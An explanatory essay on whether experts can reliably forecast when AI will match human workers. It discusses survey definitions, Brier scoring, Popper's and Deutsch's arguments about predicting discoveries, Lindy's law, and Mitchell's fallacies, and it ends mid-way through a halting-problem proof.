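# Can experts predict when AI will match human workers?

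## What experts are asked to predict and how their predictions are judged

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will gain particular abilities. A forecast is either a date or the probability that an ability will arrive by a given date. People have published such estimates since the 1950s. The most quoted ones are about human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most work. Many in the field call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

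Published predictions differ by decades. In an October 2026 interview, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, put AGI two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's summary, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A month earlier, the research project AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest in its series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. Those researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

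The two forecasts are about seventy years apart, mostly because they answer different questions. When the same survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the forecast was 2042. Some of the remaining gap of about fourteen years comes from when the forecasts were made, since the researchers answered in December 2024 and Hassabis was still saying five to ten years a year later.

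Critics of any predicted date for AI matching human workers argue that nobody understands intelligence, or what computation can do, well enough for the date to mean much. Some defenders reply that people close to a fast-moving field know more than they can put into an argument. Others think a measured trend can support a forecast even if no one understands its cause. The strength of these arguments depends a good deal on exactly what event the forecaster is predicting.

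### Test scores, milestones and workers

The most modest forecasts are of test scores in the near future. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes one such question from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. It asked how well AI would score by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and Todd estimated 32%. Running the test leaves little room for dispute about the outcome, but the score covers only what is on the test.

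A capability milestone is a specified task that an AI system either can or cannot yet do. Respondents to the December 2024 survey predicted when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. The median answer, Todd notes, was about 2054. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Milestones are nearly as easy to judge as scores, but their timing is much harder to predict because there may be no visible progress beforehand.

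AI that matches workers across the economy is a vaguer target, and forecasters define it differently. The AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reproduced in the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, requires unaided machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also lists a weaker definition of HLMI from an older survey, which requires machines that can carry out *most* professions at least as well as a typical person. The review defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The writer Scott Alexander's threshold, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A system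 might meet Alexander's threshold years before it met the AI Impacts definition, if only because the latter includes physical work such as plumbing.

The AI Impacts surveys also ask about full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Researchers place this decades after HLMI, which is odd. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that occupations are bundles of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to fill every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers are not sure why the answers differ so much, but suspect that the definitions and the framing of the questions play some part. At the least, a single date from such a survey should not be taken as the respondents' settled view.

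Forecasters have to define a question narrowly if they want to be able to settle it afterwards, and this has drawbacks. Metaculus, a website that pools many volunteers' predictions, defines AGI by four checkable conditions. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, but also too lax because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues suspect that such narrowing makes the dates on forecasting sites earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions.

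A predicted date can also refer to when AI can do the work or when it is actually used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when businesses use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right. Alexander calls the delay the "diffusion gap". In Astral Codex Ten, he gives even odds that fewer than ten years will separate an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from one that actually does half of them.

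### Who forecasts

AI Impacts surveys published researchers, who know the technology at first hand. For the latest round, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the sample probably contains too few people from the companies with the strongest models, because those companies publish less than they used to. This could matter because company researchers and academics may have different expectations. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. With only 25 interviews, it is hard to say whether the company researchers knew something more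 or had joined the companies because they already believed in explosive growth.

Company leaders see the next generation of systems before outsiders do. They also raise money based on what people expect from AI, and someone who thought AGI was far off would be unlikely to start a company to build it. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his more urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. His predicted date may still be sincere, but listeners cannot easily separate it from his effort to warn them.

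Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a few months or years ahead. They are practised at putting numbers on uncertainty, but most of them are not AI experts. Some groups of skilled forecasters have studied AI closely, but 80,000 Hours cautions that people who choose to spend their time on AI tend to think it important already. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and subject experts in one tournament on existential risks still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

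### How they arrive at a date

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) sorts published predictions by the method behind them. One is causal modelling, the standard method in physics, where someone who knows the forces and the starting conditions can calculate the result. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of what intelligence consists of and what would produce it. With a good enough theory, a forecaster could list what today's systems lack and estimate how long each missing piece would take to develop.

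Forecasters who extrapolate trends measure a rate of change and extend it, without modelling its causes. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades, and Armstrong and Sotala call it a highly successful non-causal model. Forecasters who compare AI with past cases, an approach called the "outside view", put it in a class with other things. If personal computers took about twenty years to go from invaluable to ordinary in most jobs, AI might take about as long. Such a forecast depends on whether the class is the right one.

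The remaining method is expert intuition, a judgement from experience without a stated chain of reasoning. Armstrong and Sotala found that many predictions rest on the standing of the person making them, who may have insight that can't be fully put into an argument. Outsiders can do little to check an intuition except look at the person's record, whereas they can check a trend line or dispute a comparison directly.

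In practice forecasters mix these methods. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives even odds of AGI by 2034. He begins with a trend measured by the research organisation METR, the exponential growth in the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. He adds his impression that qualities nobody measures well, such as awareness of one's situation, are improving about as fast, and he leaves some probability for very late dates, partly because of the outside view. The best-known model based on computing power, Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" of 2020, looks more like a causal theory. It uses estimates of the brain's computing capacity to hypothesise how much computation AGI would need, then uses trends to project when that much will be available. When a mixed forecast fails, it can be hard to tell which part was wrong.

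### Calibration and the Brier score

Probability forecasts have to be checked as a set, because a single outcome cannot confirm or refute a forecast of 20%. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about a fifth of the events she gives a 20% chance occur.

The usual way to score single forecasts and then average them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form it is the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

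score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will pass some test by the end of next year. If AI doesn't pass by then, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If it does, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

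Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* will score (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) on average. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.32.

But those are averages. The event happens one time in five, and when it does, the forecaster who had the chance exactly right scores 0.64, which is worse than the 0.16 scored by the one who was far off. A single event is therefore very weak evidence of either forecaster's skill, and ten events are not much better. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 20% will see four or more come true about one time in eight.

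A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If twenty of a hundred events happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Another forecaster gave twenty of the events an 80% chance, and sixteen happened. She gave the other eighty a 5% chance, and four happened. She is also calibrated, but her average score is 0.07 because she distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

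This method is hard to apply to AI forecasts for two reasons. First, the forecasts are seldom independent, because one mistaken assumption can make many of them wrong. Todd attributes several forecasts that proved too low to the same doubt about whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. Second, no one can yet score a forecast for 2042 or 2098, so analysts have to judge forecasters on nearer questions and hope that the skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues observe that Metaculus has a good record on questions that have already come due, but they warn that this does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

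### What it would mean to trust a forecast

Trusting a forecast can mean believing that it is calibrated. Nobody has earned that kind of trust in forecasting human-level AI, because nobody has a record of such forecasts whose dates have passed.

A weaker claim is that expert forecasts beat the available alternatives. A planner who needs a date will want to know whether researchers predict better than laypeople, superforecasters or a simple extrapolation of past trends. Even a poorly calibrated expert can still be the best source available. This claim can also be tested, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded from 95 older predictions that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts' dates.

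A forecast can also be good enough for a particular decision. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 1 in 20, or 5%. Experts may disagree over whether the chance is 10% or 50%, but either figure justifies the precaution. If it cost 6 units, the threshold would be 30% and the decision would depend on which experts were right. 80,000 Hours makes the point with an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't, arguing that the lack of consensus is no reason to board. That seems right, provided the 30% have some insight into aeroplanes. If they are guessing, the passenger learns little from how many of them there are. Using a forecast this way therefore still requires some link between what the experts say and what is true, though a much looser one than calibration.

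### The critique in numbered form

The case against dates for human-level AI comes down to a short argument:

1. A reliable date for the arrival of something requires a theory of that thing, an account of what it consists of and what would produce it.
2. Nobody has such a theory of intelligence.
3. Therefore dates for the arrival of human-level AI are unreliable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who relies on the predicted dates has to reject at least one premise. The argument is strongest against forecasts of when AI will match workers in general. It barely applies to forecasts of next year's score on a mathematics test, because a forecaster can estimate that from last year's scores without any view about what intelligence is.

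Researchers who have proposed their own theories of intelligence can reject premise 2. They would need to show that their theory is right and also that it yields a date, since someone can know what a thing consists of without knowing how long it will take to build.

People who extend trends reject premise 1, and Moore's law is their obvious example. The critic can answer that a trend may stop without warning if nobody knows its cause, and that a trend in test scores can be used to predict when AI will reach a given score, but not when it will replace workers. People who argue from past cases also reject premise 1, and they have to find cases similar enough to AI to be worth comparing.

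Defenders of expert intuition also reject premise 1, at least if "theory" means something a person could write down. They claim that researchers have tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't fully put into words, and that this knowledge can make a judgement reliable. The critic will ask how anyone could tell tacit knowledge from mere confidence.

One can also accept the whole argument but deny that it matters much. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for wars they do not think likely, and a date only has to be plausible for that purpose.

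If the argument succeeds, it counts against late dates as much as early ones. A critic who dismisses Hassabis's date of 2028 because nobody understands intelligence cannot rely on the researchers' date of 2098 or conclude that human-level AI must be a long way off.

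## The argument that discoveries cannot be dated in advance

The critic's first premise is that reliably predicting a date requires a theory. The most ambitious support for this premise comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who argued that no one can rationally predict the growth of knowledge. If Popper was right, and human-level AI depends on knowledge that people don't yet have, then nobody can predict when it will arrive, however much experience they have.

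### Popper's argument and the wheel

Popper's target was what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws or rhythms which social scientists can discover and use to foretell its course. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish translation of *The Poverty of Historicism*, sets out the refutation in a preface dated 1957. Its core is:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
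2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

The argument depends on step 2. Popper's informal reason for it is that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. He thought this sound, but not a proof. His more formal argument is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Once it has worked out what the result will be, it already has the result, so the prediction comes too late. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors who study one another, and concluded that a society cannot predict its own future knowledge either.

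Popper ruled out only the prediction of historical events that new knowledge could influence. He allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He argued that astronomers can forecast eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought human society was neither isolated nor repetitive. AI research looks especially hard to forecast on this account, because research produces new knowledge.

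The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. To predict an invention one has to say what it is, and describing a radically new idea amounts to inventing it.

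MacIntyre's argument covers only radically new concepts. People did imagine flying machines long before anyone built one, but MacIntyre answered this objection by saying that anybody who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. He also excluded lucky prophecies, because he was asking only about predictions with rational grounds. His argument therefore applies to human-level AI only if building such AI requires a radically new concept, and not just a new combination of existing ideas.

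### Deutsch's "Creative blocks"

David Deutsch, a physicist who pioneered quantum computation, thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) does need a new discovery. He argued this in "Creative blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible. The known laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate anything a physical object does, and a brain is a physical object. But he thought that the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

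Deutsch's explanation is that researchers have misunderstood the task. He argues that people are distinctive because they can create new explanations, which they do, as Popper described, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Nobody knows how to write a program that does this. In his view, until someone has a theory of how it works, programmers cannot say in detail what they are trying to build, and better game players, search engines and chatbots are improvements in something else. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, states that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." If that is right, forecasters who extrapolate from past AI progress are measuring the wrong thing.

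The argument, even if correct, does not imply that AGI is far away. Deutsch argues that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for doing it must lie in the small genetic difference between them. He therefore finds it plausible that only one idea is missing, though a very good one. The genetic argument is doubtful, because a small difference might work only in combination with a great deal that apes already have. But the concession is important, because someone could have that one idea next year. The talk summary adds that there is no sign of AGI being imminent, but on Deutsch's own account there might be no sign even the day before it arrived.

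### Predicting that a discovery will happen

The wheel story shows that nobody can state the content of a discovery before making it. Predicting when it will happen requires knowing much less. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten years someone would find an easier way to move heavy stones, which describes what the invention does but not how it works. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* notes that people early in the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a television set. Forecasters' definitions of human-level AI likewise specify what the machines can do but not how they work.

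Mises Wire also objects that Popper's step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. A professor could truthfully tell a class that they won't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this would not prove that the exam contained any such questions. Mises Wire accepts that the future will bring many unforeseen discoveries, but as a conjecture from past experience, not as a truth of logic. That seems right, and it weakens the case against dating discoveries in advance, because past experience can also give some idea of how often discoveries come.

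MacIntyre also argued that no program could predict which unproved statements in, say, number theory would be proved within ten years. He reasoned that it would need a procedure for picking out provable statements, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no general procedure can do this. But Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for *every* statement. MacIntyre's program would have to identify only some of the provable statements, which the theorem does not rule out. A forecaster who gives probabilities needs even less, since she can be wrong some of the time.

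So logic alone does not rule out predicting when a discovery will happen, but there is still a serious practical difficulty. People usually estimate how long a job will take from how much of it remains, and a forecaster who doesn't know what idea is missing cannot judge how much work remains.

### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala describe this difficulty by distinguishing grind, meaning a lot of hard work and money, from insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People are quite good at predicting grind, at least when they are not directly involved in the project. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, seldom come out extremely far from the announced date. Moore's law is perhaps the purest example of predictable grind, because it averages the efforts of many engineers.

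Predicting insight is much harder. Armstrong and Sotala ask how anyone would estimate when mathematicians will settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, or P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They add that AI is harder to predict in one way, because a mathematician knows exactly what needs proving, while nobody can list the insights that AI lacks. Prediction would be a little easier if several different insights could each lead to AI, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming so.

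They did not conclude that forecasts based on grind deserve more trust. A forecaster who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assumes that no new insight is necessary. That assumption needs an argument, and the predictions they collected often came without one.

The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, produced with AI in November 2026. This hardly refutes Armstrong and Sotala, since it is difficult to see what reasons anyone could have given in 2012 for naming that year. The one clue they mentioned was the problem's age, which hinted that a solution was probably not close. A rule of thumb known as Lindy's law turns this sort of clue into a number. If a wait has already lasted *T* years, the chance that it will end within the next *t* years is

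chance = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

In 2012 the hypothesis was 153 years old, so the rule would have given a 14/167 chance, or about 8%, of a proof by 2026. Events with an 8% chance happen fairly often, so a single one is little evidence for or against the rule.

By 2026, however, a forecaster had better evidence than the problem's age. AI systems were solving famous problems, and someone who followed their progress could reasonably expect them to solve more, without knowing which ones or how. (Surveyed researchers had mostly expected a success of this kind around the middle of the century.) To that extent, the distinction between grind and insight is less sharp than it looked in 2012, because steady work on better AI can produce insights. But the proof does not show that AI will supply whatever idea AI itself lacks. The Riemann hypothesis was an exact statement, and mathematicians know how to check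 a proof, whereas nobody has stated exactly what is missing from AI.

P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026, and two specialists disagreed about how soon it would be solved. On 25 November, after a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In a December post, "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown", Lance Fortnow agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but saw no good approach to proving it. He stood by an old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

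Armstrong and Sotala argue that when experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions cannot derive from their skill and experience. That may be too quick here, because Aaronson and Fortnow seem to be weighing different evidence. Aaronson is impressed by the pace of recent AI results, and Fortnow by the lack of any promising route. But neither can turn his evidence into a date, even though the question can be stated in one sentence.

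Inventors have misjudged even their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, according to the account he gave the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. The brothers flew in December 1903. Leo Szilard recalled that in early 1939 his colleague, the physicist Enrico Fermi, called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at ten per cent. Fermi led the team that produced one in December 1942.

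Wright's error is clearer because he named a period of time, apparently in discouragement after a poor season with the brothers' gliders, and was out by nearly half a century. Fermi gave a 10% probability that the thing could be done at all, and a single success does not refute that forecast. Both stories are famous because they ended so strikingly, so they cannot show how often inventors make such mistakes, or whether they are usually too pessimistic. They do show that someone who knows a subject as well as anyone alive can be less than four years from a breakthrough and have little sense that it is near.

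### Building without a theory, and waiting for a new one

Deutsch holds that a theory of how minds create explanations has to come before AGI. The way developers make current AI systems is a reason to doubt this. They choose a network, an objective and a large body of data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. The developers do not write rules for translating a sentence or proving a theorem, and they generally cannot explain in detail how the finished system works. Similarly, Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines.

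Deutsch's later essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) contains an even better counterexample. It describes the evolution of human ancestors as the only known case of thought starting, and that happened without a theory of anything. Deutsch considers whether people could repeat the process with a population of programs in a virtual world. His main objection is moral, since nobody knows how to do it without creating vast suffering. Although that is a good reason not to try, it doesn't suggest that the attempt would fail.

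People may therefore be able to build human-level AI without a theory of intelligence. They might still need one to predict when they will succeed, because developers who don't know how their system works can be surprised by what it learns to do and when. This reply doesn't refute the critic's premise, which was about dates, but the critic can no longer support it with Deutsch's claim that the theory must come first.

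In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander grants, for the sake of argument, that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become AGI, and asks how big an advance AGI would require. He dates modern deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) to 2010 and the transformer (the network design behind LLMs) to 2017. Prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say that the field went wrong at the transformer. On their view, AGI needs something about as revolutionary as the transformer or, at most, deep learning.

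Alexander applies Lindy's law to the time since each of those advances. The first two rows below give his results. For Deutsch's much bleaker view, the last row applies the same rule to the time since Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence.

| Last advance of the necessary size | Years ago | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
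| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| None since Turing (1950) | 76 | 25 years | 76 years |

The shorter waits are close to those expected by people who think LLMs will be enough, and Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm does not justify placing AGI in the indefinite future. He answers the objection that later discoveries are harder than earlier ones by arguing that fields also gain researchers as they grow and that AI is starting to help with the research. He therefore expects a shorter wait than Lindy's law suggests. He also does not expect a long delay between the new idea and its full use. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power is now in place.

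This last point may be too optimistic. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, observes that a thirty-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, yet researchers needed many years to work it out. Similarly, someone might have Deutsch's single missing idea tomorrow and still need a decade to make it work.

The bigger weakness in Alexander's estimate is that it depends heavily on the choice of starting point. Nobody can say how large the missing advance is without some view of what is missing, and the critic says nobody has one. The ranges are also very wide. The rule gives a 50% chance that the wait will last between 3 and 27 years if we count from the transformer, and between 25 and 228 years if we count from Turing. Still, even if we count from Turing, there is about a 12% chance that the wait will end within ten years. Alexander's argument works well against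 anyone who infers a long wait from the need for a new idea, but it does not produce a date that a planner could rely on.

### What Deutsch means by intelligence

Deutsch can answer that trained systems, however capable, are not what he means by general intelligence. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from narrowing the program's attention to lines of play likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could learn chess, but it could also refuse to play, choose an interesting move over a winning one, or invent a different game. It would have no fixed, testable standard of success, so developers could not produce it by setting an objective and training a program to meet it.

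Deutsch does accept that an AI system's achievements could change his mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough by this standard, because Riemann posed the problem and mathematicians already knew what would count as solving it.

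With this answer, Deutsch can keep his claim about AGI, but he has to give up most of the claim about workers. An employer who wants accounts, software or a diagnosis can usually say what good work looks like and doesn't need a worker that chooses its own motivations, and many employers would prefer one that doesn't. AI could take over most jobs without being intelligent in Deutsch's sense. He could then be right that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, but that would not matter to anyone planning for unemployment.

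To apply the argument to jobs, a defender would have to show that workers create explanations of a kind that no trained system can create. Some workers may well do this, such as a physicist looking for new theories or a mechanic facing a fault that nobody has seen before. How much this matters depends on the definition of matching workers. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so a single task of this sort would delay it until someone had Deutsch's missing idea. Trained systems might reach Alexander's threshold of 90% of knowledge-work jobs without any new theory of intelligence, because that threshold allows for quite a few tasks they can't do.

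## How little people know about their own thinking and about computation

Predicting which jobs AI will soon take over requires judging how hard each task is for a machine. Critics argue that experts are bad at this, apart from any difficulty in predicting when discoveries will happen. People tend to judge how hard a task is by how much effort it takes them, and they don't notice most of the work their own minds do. A researcher who doesn't know how she recognises a chair may badly underestimate what a machine would need to recognise one.

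### What people can report about their own minds

The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), which describes a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together in as many ways as they could. Most people never found the hardest solution by themselves, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Once they were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

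Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. One, a psychology professor, described a mental picture of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and the moving cord had not.

Nisbett and Wilson ran a simpler test in a shop, asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, not by observing the real one, and are right when the real cause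 happens to be plausible.

The two psychologists were no better at predicting what would affect people in their studies. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did matter.

More recent research suggests that their conclusion was too sweeping. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, such as size or kitchen quality, and then to say how much each feature had mattered to them. On average, the correlation between these answers and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices judged what mattered to that participant less accurately than the participant did,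 so people were probably not just inferring their reasons from their choices. A group of decision scientists had expected the participants to do worse.

People therefore often know what they were weighing. But the critic of AI forecasts only has to claim that people don't know how their minds carry out the task, and this research doesn't contradict that. Someone can know that the kitchen mattered more to her than the traffic and still have no idea how she tells a kitchen from a bathroom. Nisbett and Wilson thought the evidence for this was already clear in perception and memory. People can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they found it, they can only say that it came to them.

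### Polanyi and Moravec's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Such tacit knowledge may help an expert forecaster, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone who has to write down the steps for a machine.

AI companies met this obstacle in the 1980s, when they built "expert systems" by asking specialists for the rules they followed. The programs often failed in slightly new situations. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), this was because the specialists also relied on common sense without realizing it, so they left it out of the rules.

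In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by pointing out that animals have been evolving the ability to sense and move for something like a billion years, which has produced extremely elaborate machinery that works without conscious attention. Deliberate reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also observed that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

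The explanation is plausible, but the age of a skill is a poor guide to when machines will acquire it. Language is much younger than vision, yet trained networks matched people on a standard test of naming the objects in photographs by about 2015, several years before any program could hold a decent conversation.

Training also got round Polanyi's obstacle. Developers could give a network millions of labelled photographs instead of explaining how people recognise faces. But a researcher in 1990 could not have worked out by introspection how many photographs, or how much computing power, this would take.

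### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell argues that four mistaken assumptions make people overconfident about AI. She seldom blames a particular failed prediction on any one of them, but the connections are usually easy to see.

Her first fallacy is to treat progress on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, and expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. Admirers later called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, but chess programs of that kind did not lead to one.

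But Mitchell also included GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that some had called a step towards general intelligence. That example looks much weaker now. In a 2021 forum comment on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, which is an important part of being general. Six years after GPT-3's release, its successors write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which would have badly surprised anyone who dismissed it as no real progress towards general intelligence. They may or may not lead to AI that matches workers in general.

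Mitchell's second fallacy is to overlook Moravec's paradox and assume that what is easy for people will be easy for a machine. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought, either then or in the near future. A driver needs less than a second to see that a child is about to step off the kerb, but this is one of the things that made driving so hard to automate. Several carmakers had promised self-driving cars by 2020. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million of them within a year.

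Those dates were wrong, though driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Mitchell's list of things that are easy for people but very hard for machines included carrying on a conversation, yet more than a billion people now use AI, much of it through chatbots. Her physical examples, such as walking along a crowded pavement, seem to have held up better.

The third fallacy is being misled by the names given to programs and tests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the part "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. Mitchell applies the term to tests as well. When programs outscored people on tests with names like the General Language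 Understanding Evaluation, journalists wrote headlines about computers becoming better than humans at reading, but a program could score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. These headlines overstated what machines could already do, and a forecaster who makes the same mistake will also predict dates that are too early. Mitchell's warning about test names still applies, although her example is out of date because current models can answer questions about long documents that are new to them.

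The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. If the body and the emotions do not matter, engineers need only match the brain's computing power and find the right software. Her example is a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections. The largest networks then had billions, and he trusted hardware engineers to close the gap. Mitchell replies that human concepts depend on having a body, citing evidence from neuroscience and psychology.

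That may be true of human concepts, but language models have since learned to summarise, compare and draft documents without bodies, largely because developers made them much bigger. Hinton's prediction now looks rather good. Mitchell could answer that these systems still do not understand documents as people do. Like Deutsch's strict sense of intelligence, that would matter little to an employer replacing a paralegal, though one replacing a plumber would still need a robot.

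Mitchell gave no dates, so none of this counts as a failed forecast. But she offered these examples as cases of experts being too optimistic, and in several of them the optimists turned out to be nearer the truth. Her argument explains this quite well, because sceptics understand their own thinking no better than enthusiasts do. A sceptic's sense that machines are a long way from conversation is the same kind of intuition as Ng's about quick mental tasks.

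### Why nobody can always predict what a program will do

People's knowledge of computers is limited too, and some of the limits are provable. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. The usual modern proof is short. Suppose somebody has written a checker that always answers this question correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that does the following:

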